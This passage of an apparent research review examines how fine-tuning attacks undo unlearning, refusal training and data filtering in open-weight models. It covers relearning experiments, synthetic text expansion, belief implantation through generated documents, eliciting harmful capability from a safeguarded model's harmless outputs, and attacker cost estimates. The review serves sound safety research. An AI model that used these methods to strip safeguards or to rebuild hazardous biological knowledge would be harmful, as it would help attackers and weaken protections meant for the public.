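Singh and colleagues ran a harder test, though for a different purpose. They wrote 100 questions on five lesser-known historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. A question counts as forgotten only if the model fails on 15 paraphrases of it, each asked with and without unrelated examples before it. By this standard, their starting model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered 76% of the questions.

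The team also included five paraphrases of each question in the unlearning data, much as Yoon and colleagues recommend. They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on one of two datasets. The first was 200 general-knowledge questions and answers on subjects such as geography, biology and sport, collected with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The second was 400 questions about related historical events, which the developer had used during unlearning to protect neighbouring knowledge. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions that each model could answer.

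| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After general knowledge | After related history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, twice as many steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on text the developer wants to keep. Two hundred general-knowledge questions undid about two-thirds of its effect. Guessing cannot explain the recovery, since the answers are specific names, dates and places. The knowledge returned even though the unlearning data included paraphrases, so paraphrasing alone does not protect every method. These paraphrases may have been less varied than those of Yoon and colleagues, who discarded any that were too similar.

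KL-Div and JensUn, the team's own method, train the model to answer "No idea". They differ in how they measure the distance from that answer. If q is the probability that the model currently gives to the desired token, the sizes of the two training signals are

KL-Div: 2(1 − q)

JensUn: q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q)

At the start of unlearning, q is tiny. When q = 0.001, the gradient is about 2 for KL-Div and about 0.007 for JensUn, so KL-Div makes large changes immediately and damages the model, while JensUn makes small changes at first and can run for longer.

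The longer run is also the one that withstood both datasets. In a further test on that question set, the model recovered at most 9 of 60 answers on three of the five events after the team gave the attacker the forgotten questions and answers on the other two. Singh and colleagues describe JensUn as the only method robust to relearning. However, general knowledge raised RMU's score by only two or three points, so much of RMU's disadvantage in that test comes from weaker initial unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues' attacks, described earlier, restored most of RMU's WMDP-Bio score. RMU's robustness evidently depends on the subject and the attack data.

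The JensUn results are a serious exception to the claim that suppressed knowledge always returns easily. But they come from models with at most 8 billion parameters and cover a hundred isolated facts, much less than a field of science. Resistance to one set of attacks also does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

### A generator that need not know the subject

In all four studies, language models wrote at least some of the relearning text, and the most useful text did not require expertise in the forgotten subject. GPT-4o wrote the trivia about other fictional worlds. Mistral-7B helped produce questions on sport and geography that brought back facts about the Salem witch trials. A generator that refuses to discuss a dangerous subject, or lacks information about it, could still write such text.

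If sentence form is what matters, generated text suits the attack particularly well, because a model can write any content in the same pattern and can change the pattern just as easily. The attacker has to guess the form of the developer's forget set, which is easy for WMDP because the set consists of journal papers. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service could reject data on a forbidden subject, but Yoon and colleagues note that harmless text with the right form is much harder to detect. Nobody screens the data when people fine-tune an open-weight model on their own machines.

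However, the attacker has to ask for variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and model-written answers to the same general questions. The models' answers were about three times as long but used a less varied vocabulary, averaging 80 on a 100-point scale of lexical diversity, against 89 for the human answers. A generator that isn't asked for variety may therefore cover a narrow range of forms. This would matter mainly if the developer had paraphrased the forget set widely.

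### Refusal training

Knowledge is even easier to uncover when the safeguard only trains the model to refuse, because the data then just has to get the model to answer again. Yoon and colleagues compared unlearning with two methods that train a model to decline questions about the forgotten authors. The models trained to decline stopped giving the names sooner, but relearning restored almost all of the names within a few steps.

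Schaffelder and Gatt compared human-written and model-written versions of such data. They took Dolly, a collection of roughly 15,000 everyday questions and tasks with human-written responses, and had models of various sizes write their own responses. They then fine-tuned the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on either the human-written or the model-written responses, and asked the resulting models harmful questions. Both kinds of data weakened the safeguards, although neither was chosen to encourage harmful answers. The human-written data also tended to lower output quality, while the model-written data tended to preserve it.

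This difference affects how to measure tamper resistance. Zloczower and colleagues argue that an attack has not succeeded if the model complies but is no longer useful, so data that preserves quality can lower R even if it breaks the safeguard no faster. A likely reason for the difference is that model-written text is closer to what the target model already produces. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a median perplexity of 7.0 on the human responses and 2.6 on responses from other small models. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a value of 7 is like choosing evenly among seven options. Fine-tuning on more familiar text should disturb the model less, although Schaffelder and Gatt do not establish that this is the cause.

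Some safeguards fail without any further training of the model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study of three open-weight models, found that manipulating prompts or internal representations sharply raised the rate of harmful responses, even with safeguards designed to withstand harmful fine-tuning.

### Where the argument stops

All the relearning experiments above begin with a model that had learned the material before someone suppressed it. In Yoon and colleagues' control, a model that had never read about the ten authors could not name them, however closely the fine-tuning questions matched the test. Filtered models behaved much the same way when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on WikiText.

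The argument therefore applies to refusal training and most unlearning, but it gives little reason to doubt pretraining data filtering. Relearning might recover what a model learned from documents that the filter missed. The toy experiment with names suggests that such recovery would be limited, since a pair that occurred only once in the training strings never came back. An attacker who faces a well-filtered model still needs text containing the missing facts, which general knowledge and trivia about Frodo Baggins will not supply. Whether another model can write that text is a separate question.

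## The case that another model can supply the data

On the third view, the attacker can have another model write the text that a filtered model needs, which would lower the dataset cost a(D) in the formula above. That other model can produce millions of words for little more than the price of the computing time, so if training on that text works as well as training on human-written papers, collecting data is no longer a barrier.

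The direct test would be to take a model whose developer had filtered a subject out of its training data, fine-tune it on accurate generated text about that subject, and compare the result with fine-tuning on human-written text. A short search found no such study, either on filtered models or on models with tamper-resistant safeguards. In the relearning experiments, the generated text only had to uncover knowledge already in the models. The case for this view therefore depends on two studies that come close to the direct test and on experiments with unprotected models.

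### The closest experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on model-written biology, the deliberately false documents mentioned earlier. They hoped this would make it harder to train accurate knowledge of the subject into the models later. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rewrite the WMDP research papers in two versions, one with changes that a non-expert would not notice and one that departed drastically from the original and kept referring to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the last stage of pretraining.

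The false papers slowed later attacks slightly at best, and they often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. False text should not teach correct answers, so the team suspects that training on text that resembles biology writing made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. Another possibility is that the subtler rewrites kept a good deal of accurate background. A higher score after training on generated text therefore does not prove that the model learned facts from it.

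In the other study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b further to see how dangerous a skilled attacker with a seven-figure computing budget could make it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of the model's pretraining data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Some of the new training data was written by a model and targeted the skill on which gpt-oss-120b lagged furthest behind human experts. Many of its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it stopped refusing, but it stayed below the experts on the targeted skill.

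The study does not isolate the effect of the model-written material, and it is unclear how much the model had to relearn. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose developers had not cut its biology data in the same way, did about as well as the study's model on both general and biological tests, so the cut may have removed little knowledge. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have, which supports the scarcity view.

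### Where the content comes from

Whether an attacker still has to collect documents depends on where the facts in the generated text come from, as in the earlier example of the model that never learned cardiology.

The generator could write a cardiology textbook from memory, so the attacker would need no documents. However, the generator can supply only the facts it knows, and it may fill gaps with plausible inventions. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books, most of them obscure. It answered 51.3% correctly from memory and 86.1% with the right text in the prompt. Guessing would earn 25%, and the much smaller Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% without the texts, so common sense and the wording of the questions probably account for a good part of GPT-4's 51.3%. If GPT-4 wrote a book about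 these texts from memory, it would omit or garble much of what they say.

A generator would do far better on cardiology, which is a common subject. It is likely to do less well on dangerous subjects, because its developer may have filtered them out of the training data or trained the model to refuse them.

Alternatively, the attacker could give the generator some cardiology papers to restate and expand. The output can then contain facts the generator never learned, and it is more likely to be accurate. Yang and colleagues designed their method this way because they worried that a model writing from memory would make things up. But someone still has to find the papers, and the output will lack any fact that is in neither the papers nor the generator's memory.

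A third option is harmless text from a related field, such as kidney physiology. This requires no cardiology documents, and a generator that refuses to discuss cardiology may still write it. It can teach the vocabulary, methods and reasoning that the two fields share, but not facts specific to cardiology, which the model would have to infer or already know.

### Expanding a small set of documents

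Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that expansion works. They used GPT-4 Turbo to expand 265 texts from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, or 350 times as many, then trained Llama 3 8B on the generated text and some ordinary web text. In this method, called synthetic continued pretraining, the model keeps predicting next words as it did in pretraining, but on many generated restatements of a small set of documents. The team's version, EntiGraph, identifies the people, places and concepts in a document and generates discussions of how they relate.

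The table shows accuracy on the 4,609 questions.

| Model | Help in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 39.5% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the generated text | None | 56.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieved passages | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B trained on the generated text | Retrieved passages | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | The whole source text | 86.1% |

Training on the generated text raised accuracy by 16.7 points, 80% of the 20.9-point gain from retrieval. But retrieval is a weak baseline here, because a small model gets only part of the benefit of the passages it retrieves. GPT-4's score shows that the texts contain answers to many more of the questions than Llama 3 8B could answer, with or without training.

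The gain extended beyond multiple-choice questions. After some further training to follow instructions, the model could summarise an article when given only its title and author. When the team asked for longer summaries, the model added more claims that were true and important, and only a few more that were false. A model trained on the original texts mostly added false claims. These results make it unlikely that the training taught only test-taking tricks, as O'Brien and colleagues suspected their false papers had done.

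Training on the original 1.3 million tokens alone made Llama 3 8B slightly worse. Training on plain paraphrases helped, but much less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text. The team stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens. With EntiGraph, accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the quantity of generated text doubled, up to 455 million tokens.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a dissertation-length treatment of the same idea, reports the same token counts and the same 80% figure, so it is not an independent replication. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) provides separate evidence from a model that writes its own study material from a fixed body of knowledge. Training on this material improved recall of the facts, and recall kept improving with more data for longer than it did with other kinds of synthetic text. The researchers then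 generated a trillion tokens from Wikipedia and trained a model, Meta WikiExpert, on them. They also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on new facts can make a model hallucinate more, or leave it able to recite a fact but not use it.

### Why varied restatements teach more than repetition

Suppose a document says "Ada Berg directs the Arden Museum". Each training pass over this sentence makes the model better at continuing "Ada Berg directs", but may do little to help it answer "Who runs the Arden Museum?", which requires getting from the museum to the name. Researchers use the term "reversal curse" for this problem, in which a model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when given B. Repeating the sentence a hundred times does not help much, but adding a single sentence that starts with the museum does. Yang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model needs hundreds or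 thousands of different formulations to learn a fact reliably.

Models can also miss facts that follow from two separate statements. If a later page says that the Arden Museum is in Tromsø, a human reader concludes that Berg works in Tromsø. A model trained on the two sentences may learn both but never infer the conclusion. A generated discussion of Berg and Tromsø states it outright, so the model can learn it directly. Paraphrasing does not have this effect, because it rewrites the document one sentence at a time and never combines the two statements.

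Yang and colleagues turn this into a simple mathematical model. Knowledge consists of links between V items, so there are N = V(V − 1) possible links, counting each direction separately. In each round, the generator picks two items at random. If the source documents connect them through a chain of links, it writes out the chain and adds the direct link. The trained model knows exactly the links that someone has written down. If k of the N possible picks would cause a particular link to appear, the probability that it has appeared after t rounds is

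1 − (1 − k/N)ᵗ

With ten items, N is 90. After 90 rounds, a link that any of ten picks would produce is almost certain to have appeared. A link that only one pick would produce has appeared with probability 1 − (89/90)⁹⁰, or about 63%. The generator therefore covers the well-connected facts quickly and takes much longer over the rest. Averaged over all links, the model's knowledge grows as

K(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k)(1 − k/N)ᵗ)

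Here p is the share of possible links that appear explicitly in the source documents, C is roughly the share that one can deduce from them, and μ(k) measures how common each value of k is. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and K levels off at p + C.

A curve of this shape closely fits the measured accuracies, but its formula has enough adjustable parameters to fit many rising curves. The ceiling is more informative. In Yang and colleagues' account, the generator "rearranges" what the documents contain and adds only what follows from them. Their mathematics leaves out any knowledge GPT-4 added from its own memory, which could have raised the real scores. Repeating the experiment with a generator that knows much less would show how much GPT-4's own knowledge contributed.

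### What expansion could do to a filtered model

These results suggest that the main attack by O'Brien and colleagues was less severe than its 305 million tokens imply. The simulated attacker trained on research papers in their original form, and in Yang and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3 8B learned nothing measurable from the original texts. The comparison is loose, because the WMDP papers contain over a hundred times as much text as the 265 articles and books, and several papers may state the same fact in different words. Still, the filtered models might have learned more from the same papers, or from fewer, if a generator had restated them in many ways.

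However, expansion solves only part of the attacker's problem. About 16 papers' worth of PubMed text undid document filtering in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi tested. Expanding 16 papers 350-fold would yield 35 million tokens, far more than that attack used, but those tokens would cover only what is in the papers and what follows from it. If the attacker lacks the one paper that describes a crucial method, restating other papers won't help unless the generator can supply the method. The scarcity view is therefore weakest for subjects with a small but complete published literature and strongest for knowledge that nobody has published.

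The expanded text also takes longer to train on. Yang and colleagues trained on their 455 million tokens twice, for a total of 910 million, three times as many as in the 17-hour attack on the filtered models. On the same hardware, a model of similar size would need two or three days. In the cost formula, generated text lowers a(D) and may raise R, but training is cheap enough that the attacker's total cost still falls.

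It is harder to say whether a filtered model would learn as well as Llama 3 8B did. Llama lacked the contents of the 265 texts, but it had background knowledge of their subjects, including dentistry, films and science fiction. A filtered model lacks much of a whole field, and new facts may be harder to learn without the related concepts. However, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a biology abstract, so they evidently have enough background to follow such text.

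### Implanting a belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning is a related technique for giving a model a chosen belief. A generator writes many documents that take a claim for granted, such as news articles, textbook passages and commentary, and researchers fine-tune a model on them. The experiments below use invented, false claims. A model cannot have picked these up in pretraining, so any belief in them must come from the generated text. The researchers supply the content as a short description, so nobody has to collect documents.

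In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers had Claude revise the documents to see which features mattered. The technique worked best when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly. Realism mattered much less. Replacing fictional people and institutions with famous ones, or removing all affiliations, made little difference. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened belief in the claim somewhat, especially on tests that were themselves technical.

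An attacker would therefore not need to produce convincing imitations of journal articles. Inconsistency may also explain why the false biology papers had so little effect. O'Brien and colleagues had each paper rewritten separately and suspect that the results never formed a coherent set of false beliefs. They conclude that implanting beliefs this way is difficult on a large scale.

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), compares the technique with a variant in which the model learns to believe whatever claims appear in its prompt. For the original technique, the researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 generated documents for a single claim. When a user argued against the claim over several turns, these models held on to it better than models that got it from the prompt. Training on generated documents can thus produce a fairly stable belief, at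 least for one claim at a time.

At ten thousand documents per claim, the material for a cardiology exam with 1,000 independent facts would run to ten million documents. The requirement is probably much lower, because the researchers did not look for the minimum and because a false claim has to override what the model has already learned. The EntiGraph results also suggest that the same documents can teach many facts.

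The technique implants false claims by the same process as true ones, which is a problem for an attacker who relies on the generator's memory. If the generator makes the same mistake in every document, the fine-tuned model will learn the mistake as firmly as the facts, and an attacker without expertise will not notice.

### Harmless text from a related field

The remaining option avoids the dangerous subject. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless answers from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then graded them on eight harmful tasks in a neighbouring subject. The approach is relevant because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would refuse those tasks if asked directly.

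They report the result as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between the weaker and the stronger model that fine-tuning closes:

PGR = (fine-tuned − base) / (strong − base)

Suppose a small model scores 40 on a cardiology exam, a strong model scores 90, and the small model scores 60 after fine-tuning. The PGR is (60 − 40)/(90 − 40), or 40%. A model that rises from 80 to 84 against the same strong model also has a PGR of 40%, so the measure does not show whether the final model is good enough to be useful or dangerous. The PGR is negative if fine-tuning makes the model worse, and exceeds 100% if the fine-tuned model outscores the strong one.

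Averaged over the eight tasks, the PGR ranged from 24.7% for the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, to 38.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. A cruder grading method that counts technical terms gave 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, but Kaunismaa and colleagues found that this method misses most errors, so the lower figures are more credible.

The team ran two comparisons to check that the stronger model was responsible for the gains. In one, they trained each model on public textbooks in the same science, from school to undergraduate level. In the other, they trained each model on answers it had written itself. Both produced small gains or made the models worse, although the amounts of text were similar, at 9.7 million tokens from the stronger model, 14 million from the textbooks and 7 to 9 million from the models themselves. The comparison with self-written answers is more convincing because the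 procedure was otherwise the same. The textbooks were running text rather than answers to questions, and they may also have been too elementary.

The team also trained Llama 3.3 70B on harmless and harmful data about the target subject, both written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared the results. The harmful set gave a PGR of 50.9% and the harmless set 33.7%, so restricting the data to harmless text reduced the attacker's gain by about a third. Harmless data on less closely related subjects recovered only 7% to 29%. Since those answers were similar in length and layout, the models must have gained more than a better writing style.

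The gain also depends on the generator. When Claude 4 Opus wrote the harmless answers, the PGR for Llama 3.3 70B rose to 71.1%. Harmless text from this newer generator improved the model more than harmful text from an older one. The formula still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as the "strong" score, so the PGR does not measure how close Llama came to Claude 4 Opus. More data also helped, but on some tasks there was no further benefit after about 500 examples.

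These results do not show that filtering fails, because all four models had ordinary pretraining and none had a tamper-resistant safeguard. The models did not refuse the tasks before fine-tuning, so the gains do not come from breaking a refusal. But their pretraining data presumably included a great deal about the target subject, and the harmless answers may have taught them to use that knowledge better. If so, the experiment uncovered hidden or poorly organised knowledge, as in the relearning experiments, and much of the gain could vanish in a model whose pretraining data had nothing about the subject. If the answers mainly taught methods that the two subjects share, a filtered model could learn those too, but it would still need another source for the facts that the filter removed.

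## Whether a capable generator makes the safeguarded model unnecessary

Anyone with a generator that can write a correct cardiology textbook can also ask it questions about cardiology. An attacker may therefore have no reason to train a filtered model on the textbook, even if doing so would teach the model the subject.

### The redundancy objection

The objection is that an attacker gains nothing by fine-tuning the safeguarded model on generated text. Such text can teach a model a subject only if it is largely correct. A generator that can write largely correct text can usually answer questions on the subject too, so the attacker already has the help that the fine-tuned model would give. If the generator cannot write such text, the fine-tuning will fail. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar point about documents pasted into a prompt.

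If the objection is right, generated text would not make the safeguarded model more dangerous in practice, since nobody would need to attack it. But the safeguard would also protect very little, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

The objection holds only if the attacker can keep using the generator, the generator will answer dangerous questions, and it is at least as good as the fine-tuned model at whatever the attacker needs. Any of these conditions may be false.

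### If access to the generator is temporary or monitored

The companies behind the leading closed models can withdraw access to them. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind vet users who want advanced capabilities and monitor account activity. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had misused Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work. An attacker who expects to lose access could first collect text from a closed model, then use it to train a local model that nobody else can switch off.

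There is good evidence that providers remove users, but none of the studies described so far tested whether an attacker could gather enough useful text before being removed. Requesting thousands of documents on a dangerous subject is also easier to notice than asking a few questions. An attacker who did gather the text could search it, or paste parts of it into another model's prompt, instead of training on it. Casper and colleagues suspect that a model with expertise in a subject would search better than one without, as human experts do, but they know of no direct test in large models.

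This reply fails if the generator is an open-weight model, because the attacker can keep it indefinitely. In RAND's interview *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra says her team tested several open-weight models and found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove their safeguards. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that the largest models still take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which limits who can use them this way.

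### If the generator supplies only harmless pieces

A generator may refuse dangerous questions but answer harmless ones from a neighbouring field. The attacker then cannot use it directly for the dangerous task, so a second model is still useful. This reply has the best experimental support, from the work by Kaunismaa and colleagues described earlier, although they did not test filtered models.

### If the safeguarded model is stronger in other respects

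A generator might be accurate about cardiology but poor at long chains of reasoning or at using software. If a newer filtered model is better at these tasks, fine-tuning it on the generator's text could produce a model that outperforms both. This is a realistic situation because older unrestricted models stay in circulation while newer models improve.

The evidence for this reply is weak. Filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt contained the right abstract, so a model can combine outside knowledge with its own general ability. But that result involved no fine-tuning. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested the reverse case, where the generator was the stronger model.

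Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions to cybersecurity exercises. This did not improve gpt-oss's performance on the exercises, even when gpt-oss first reworded the solutions in its own style. The result is only weak evidence against the reply, because the exercises depend more on skill than on facts the model lacks, and gpt-oss had already had extensive training in similar skills.

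### How much the text can carry

The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts a limit on what generated text can teach. Let W be the facts of a domain, G the generator, D the text it writes and θ′ the fine-tuned model. Suppose for now that the model starts with no knowledge of the domain and that the generator writes from memory. The chain is then

W → G → D → θ′

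and each item depends on the facts only through the item before it. Mutual information, I(A; B), measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. The inequality states that it cannot grow along the chain:

I(W; θ′) ≤ I(W; D) ≤ I(W; G)

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. In the notation used here, one can split the information that D and θ′ jointly hold about W in two ways:

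I(W; D, θ′) = I(W; D) + I(W; θ′ | D) = I(W; θ′) + I(W; D | θ′)

The term I(W; θ′ | D) is zero because θ′ depends on W only through D, and I(W; D | θ′) cannot be negative, so I(W; θ′) is at most I(W; D). The same argument applies to the earlier link.

In a real attack, the generator may also have source documents S, and the safeguarded model θ₀ may already know something about the domain. The limits become

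I(W; D) ≤ I(W; G) + I(W; S | G)

I(W; θ′) ≤ I(W; θ₀) + I(W; D | θ₀)

Suppose cardiology consists of 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no facts, each worth one bit. The generator has learned 600 of them, and the attacker's papers contain another 100, so the generated text can contain at most 700. If the filtered model had already learned another 20 from documents that the filter missed, fine-tuning on the text can raise its total to at most 720. Generating more text can't supply the other 280.

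Errors lower the limit further. If the generator is right about each fact with probability p and gives no sign of which answers are wrong, each fact is worth

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.9 this comes to about 0.53. Repeating the same answer in a thousand documents does not raise that figure.

*Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar limit for Fisher information, which measures how precisely a sample pins down an unknown quantity. A synthetic sample can contribute no more Fisher information than the original sample it was derived from, and it can contribute even less if the original overlaps with data the analyst already has. Similarly, when two language models are trained on much the same public text, much of the information one could supply is already in the other.

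Li, Sun and Deng stress that the inequality rules out improvement only when a model trains on its own output without any outside signal. In their example, a model that judged other models' answers was repeatedly trained on its own verdicts and became steadily stricter until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed. A separate generator is an outside source, so the safeguarded model can learn something new from it. A reliable checker could raise the limit further by removing errors that the generator cannot detect. In programming, running the code provides such a check, but laboratory science often requires an expert or an experiment.

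### Information and ease of use

The inequality limits what a text contains, but it does not say how easily a reader can use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, a 2020 paper on usable information, illustrates the difference with encryption. An encrypted message and its plain version hold the same information in the formal sense, but most readers can use only the plain one. Let V be the set of methods available to the reader, X the encrypted message, t the decryption procedure and Y what the reader wants to predict. Then

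I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0

so processing can increase usable information even though it adds nothing in the formal sense.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to training data. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games by learning only from games against itself. The rules determined which moves were good, but finding them took a great deal of computation. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They caution that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task.

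A generator can combine scattered papers into a clear explanation and work out what follows from them. But if nobody has tested which of two heart drugs saves more lives, rewriting existing papers will not reveal the answer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* makes the same distinction about language models, which cannot run experiments but make existing knowledge much easier to find and combine.

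The inequality therefore does not prove the redundancy objection. In the example with 1,000 facts, the fine-tuned model could know 720 while the generator knew 600, and it might also be better at using what it knows. However, 100 of the extra facts come from the attacker's papers, which the attacker could have given directly to the generator.

### What $1,500 of text buys

The WMDP papers come to about 152 million tokens, half of the 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' two-pass attack. At an assumed price of $10 per million generated tokens, the same volume of text costs

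152.5 × $10 = $1,525

or about $1,500. That is less than 1% of the WMDP team's $200,000, which also covered the test questions. Against O'Brien and colleagues' lower estimate for a fine-tuning set alone, the gap is smaller: generated text would cost about a thirteenth of a $20,000 dataset. The conclusion does not depend much on the assumed price, since even at $100 per million tokens the text would cost only about $15,000.

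This calculation covers only the cost of generating the text, not of checking that it is correct, and it assumes that the attacker has a generator that will write on the subject. If the generated set contains as many documents as the original, 24,453, and an expert charges $50 to spend an hour checking each one, checking them all would cost about $1.2 million. Checking a random 1% would cost about $12,000, eight times as much as generating the whole set, and would only estimate the error rate without correcting the other 99%. Published papers contain errors too, but their authors and reviewers have already done some of the checking.

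Novices are poorly placed to do this work themselves. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in which people with little biology experience used language models to help them with laboratory tasks. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that incorrect advice was frequent and concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The trial took place in 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes.

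Errors in the generator's output are a problem whether an attacker questions it directly or trains another model on its text. But an attacker who asks directly needs to check only the answers they intend to use, while one who builds a dataset has to consider errors anywhere in it. This extra work strengthens the objection that an attacker with a capable generator doesn't need the safeguarded model.

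### How OpenAI judged gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI faced a similar question about how much the model would add to what an attacker could already get. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviewed the worst-case study by Wallace and colleagues, whose training methods appear above, and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach that level. On the second question, OpenAI found that existing open models came close to the fine-tuned model's scores on most tests.

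Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). The table shows the fine-tuned model's results on four biology tests.

| What the test covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
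| Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on biological risks | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

In four further tests with SecureBio, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The fine-tuned gpt-oss could also search the web while answering. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of its improvement in biology to browsing and to the removal of refusals. Some of the knowledge behind its scores therefore came from the web, so the scores alone do not show how much biology fine-tuning added to the weights.

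The comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The team did not fine-tune the other open-weight models in the same way, so an attacker could have got more out of them than their scores suggest. However, most of the tests were harmless proxies, and several results were too noisy to distinguish the models.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a standard based only on added risk can miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each of ten successive open-weight models scored three points higher on a cardiology exam than the best model before it, no single release would look like a major advance, but the tenth would be 30 points above the starting level. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well. Their conclusion changed slightly between versions. The 2025 paper states that the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, while the version published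 at a 2026 conference concludes that the net new harm from the release is limited.

Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### The comparison in 2026

The open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison are now out of date. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. In 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a successor to the Kimi K2 that OpenAI had tested. According to CBS News, Moonshot claims that K3 trails the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic overall but beats Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. In RAND's biosecurity study, which is more relevant here, Guerra's team found the open-weight models "quite comparable" to frontier models.

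A model like gpt-oss would add less to the available capabilities now than it did in 2025. A release that goes beyond K3 would need a new assessment, because the 2025 result doesn't cover it. The newer models also strengthen the redundancy objection. An attacker who can remove the safeguards from a capable open-weight model has an unrestricted generator that nobody can take away. If one developer filters its pretraining data but others release equally capable models without filtering theirs, the attacker can use one of those models instead.

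### Controls on the generator

Where a good generator is available, an attacker has less trouble producing enough text than finding a generator that won't refuse the requests and someone who can tell whether its output is correct. Developers can do little to make checking harder, but they can control access to closed generators.

Providers of closed models can vet people who want help with sensitive science. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model* describes a programme that gives approved developers and government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research. Google DeepMind plans a similar arrangement with Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining vetting with filtering. A closed model would lack the sensitive knowledge, and the provider would let it consult a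 database of that knowledge only when serving trusted users.

Monitoring can catch people who ask for large amounts of dangerous text, but is less likely to catch someone who asks only harmless questions, as Kaunismaa and colleagues did. Providers that let customers fine-tune closed models must also monitor the training data. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning broke the safeguards of both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama-2, and argues that restricting open weights therefore misses the underlying problem. This argument is only partly convincing, because the provider of a closed model can still inspect the training data and close the customer's account.

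None of these controls works on a generator whose weights are already public, so the decision to release weights matters more. Tse and colleagues, from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, recommend more cautious capability thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They also recommend considering where people will use a model, who might misuse it and how well society could cope. Casper and colleagues suggest that developers start with limited access and watch for unexpected uses before releasing the weights. RAND recommends barriers outside AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, in case an attacker gets past the controls on models.

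### What the controls cost legitimate users

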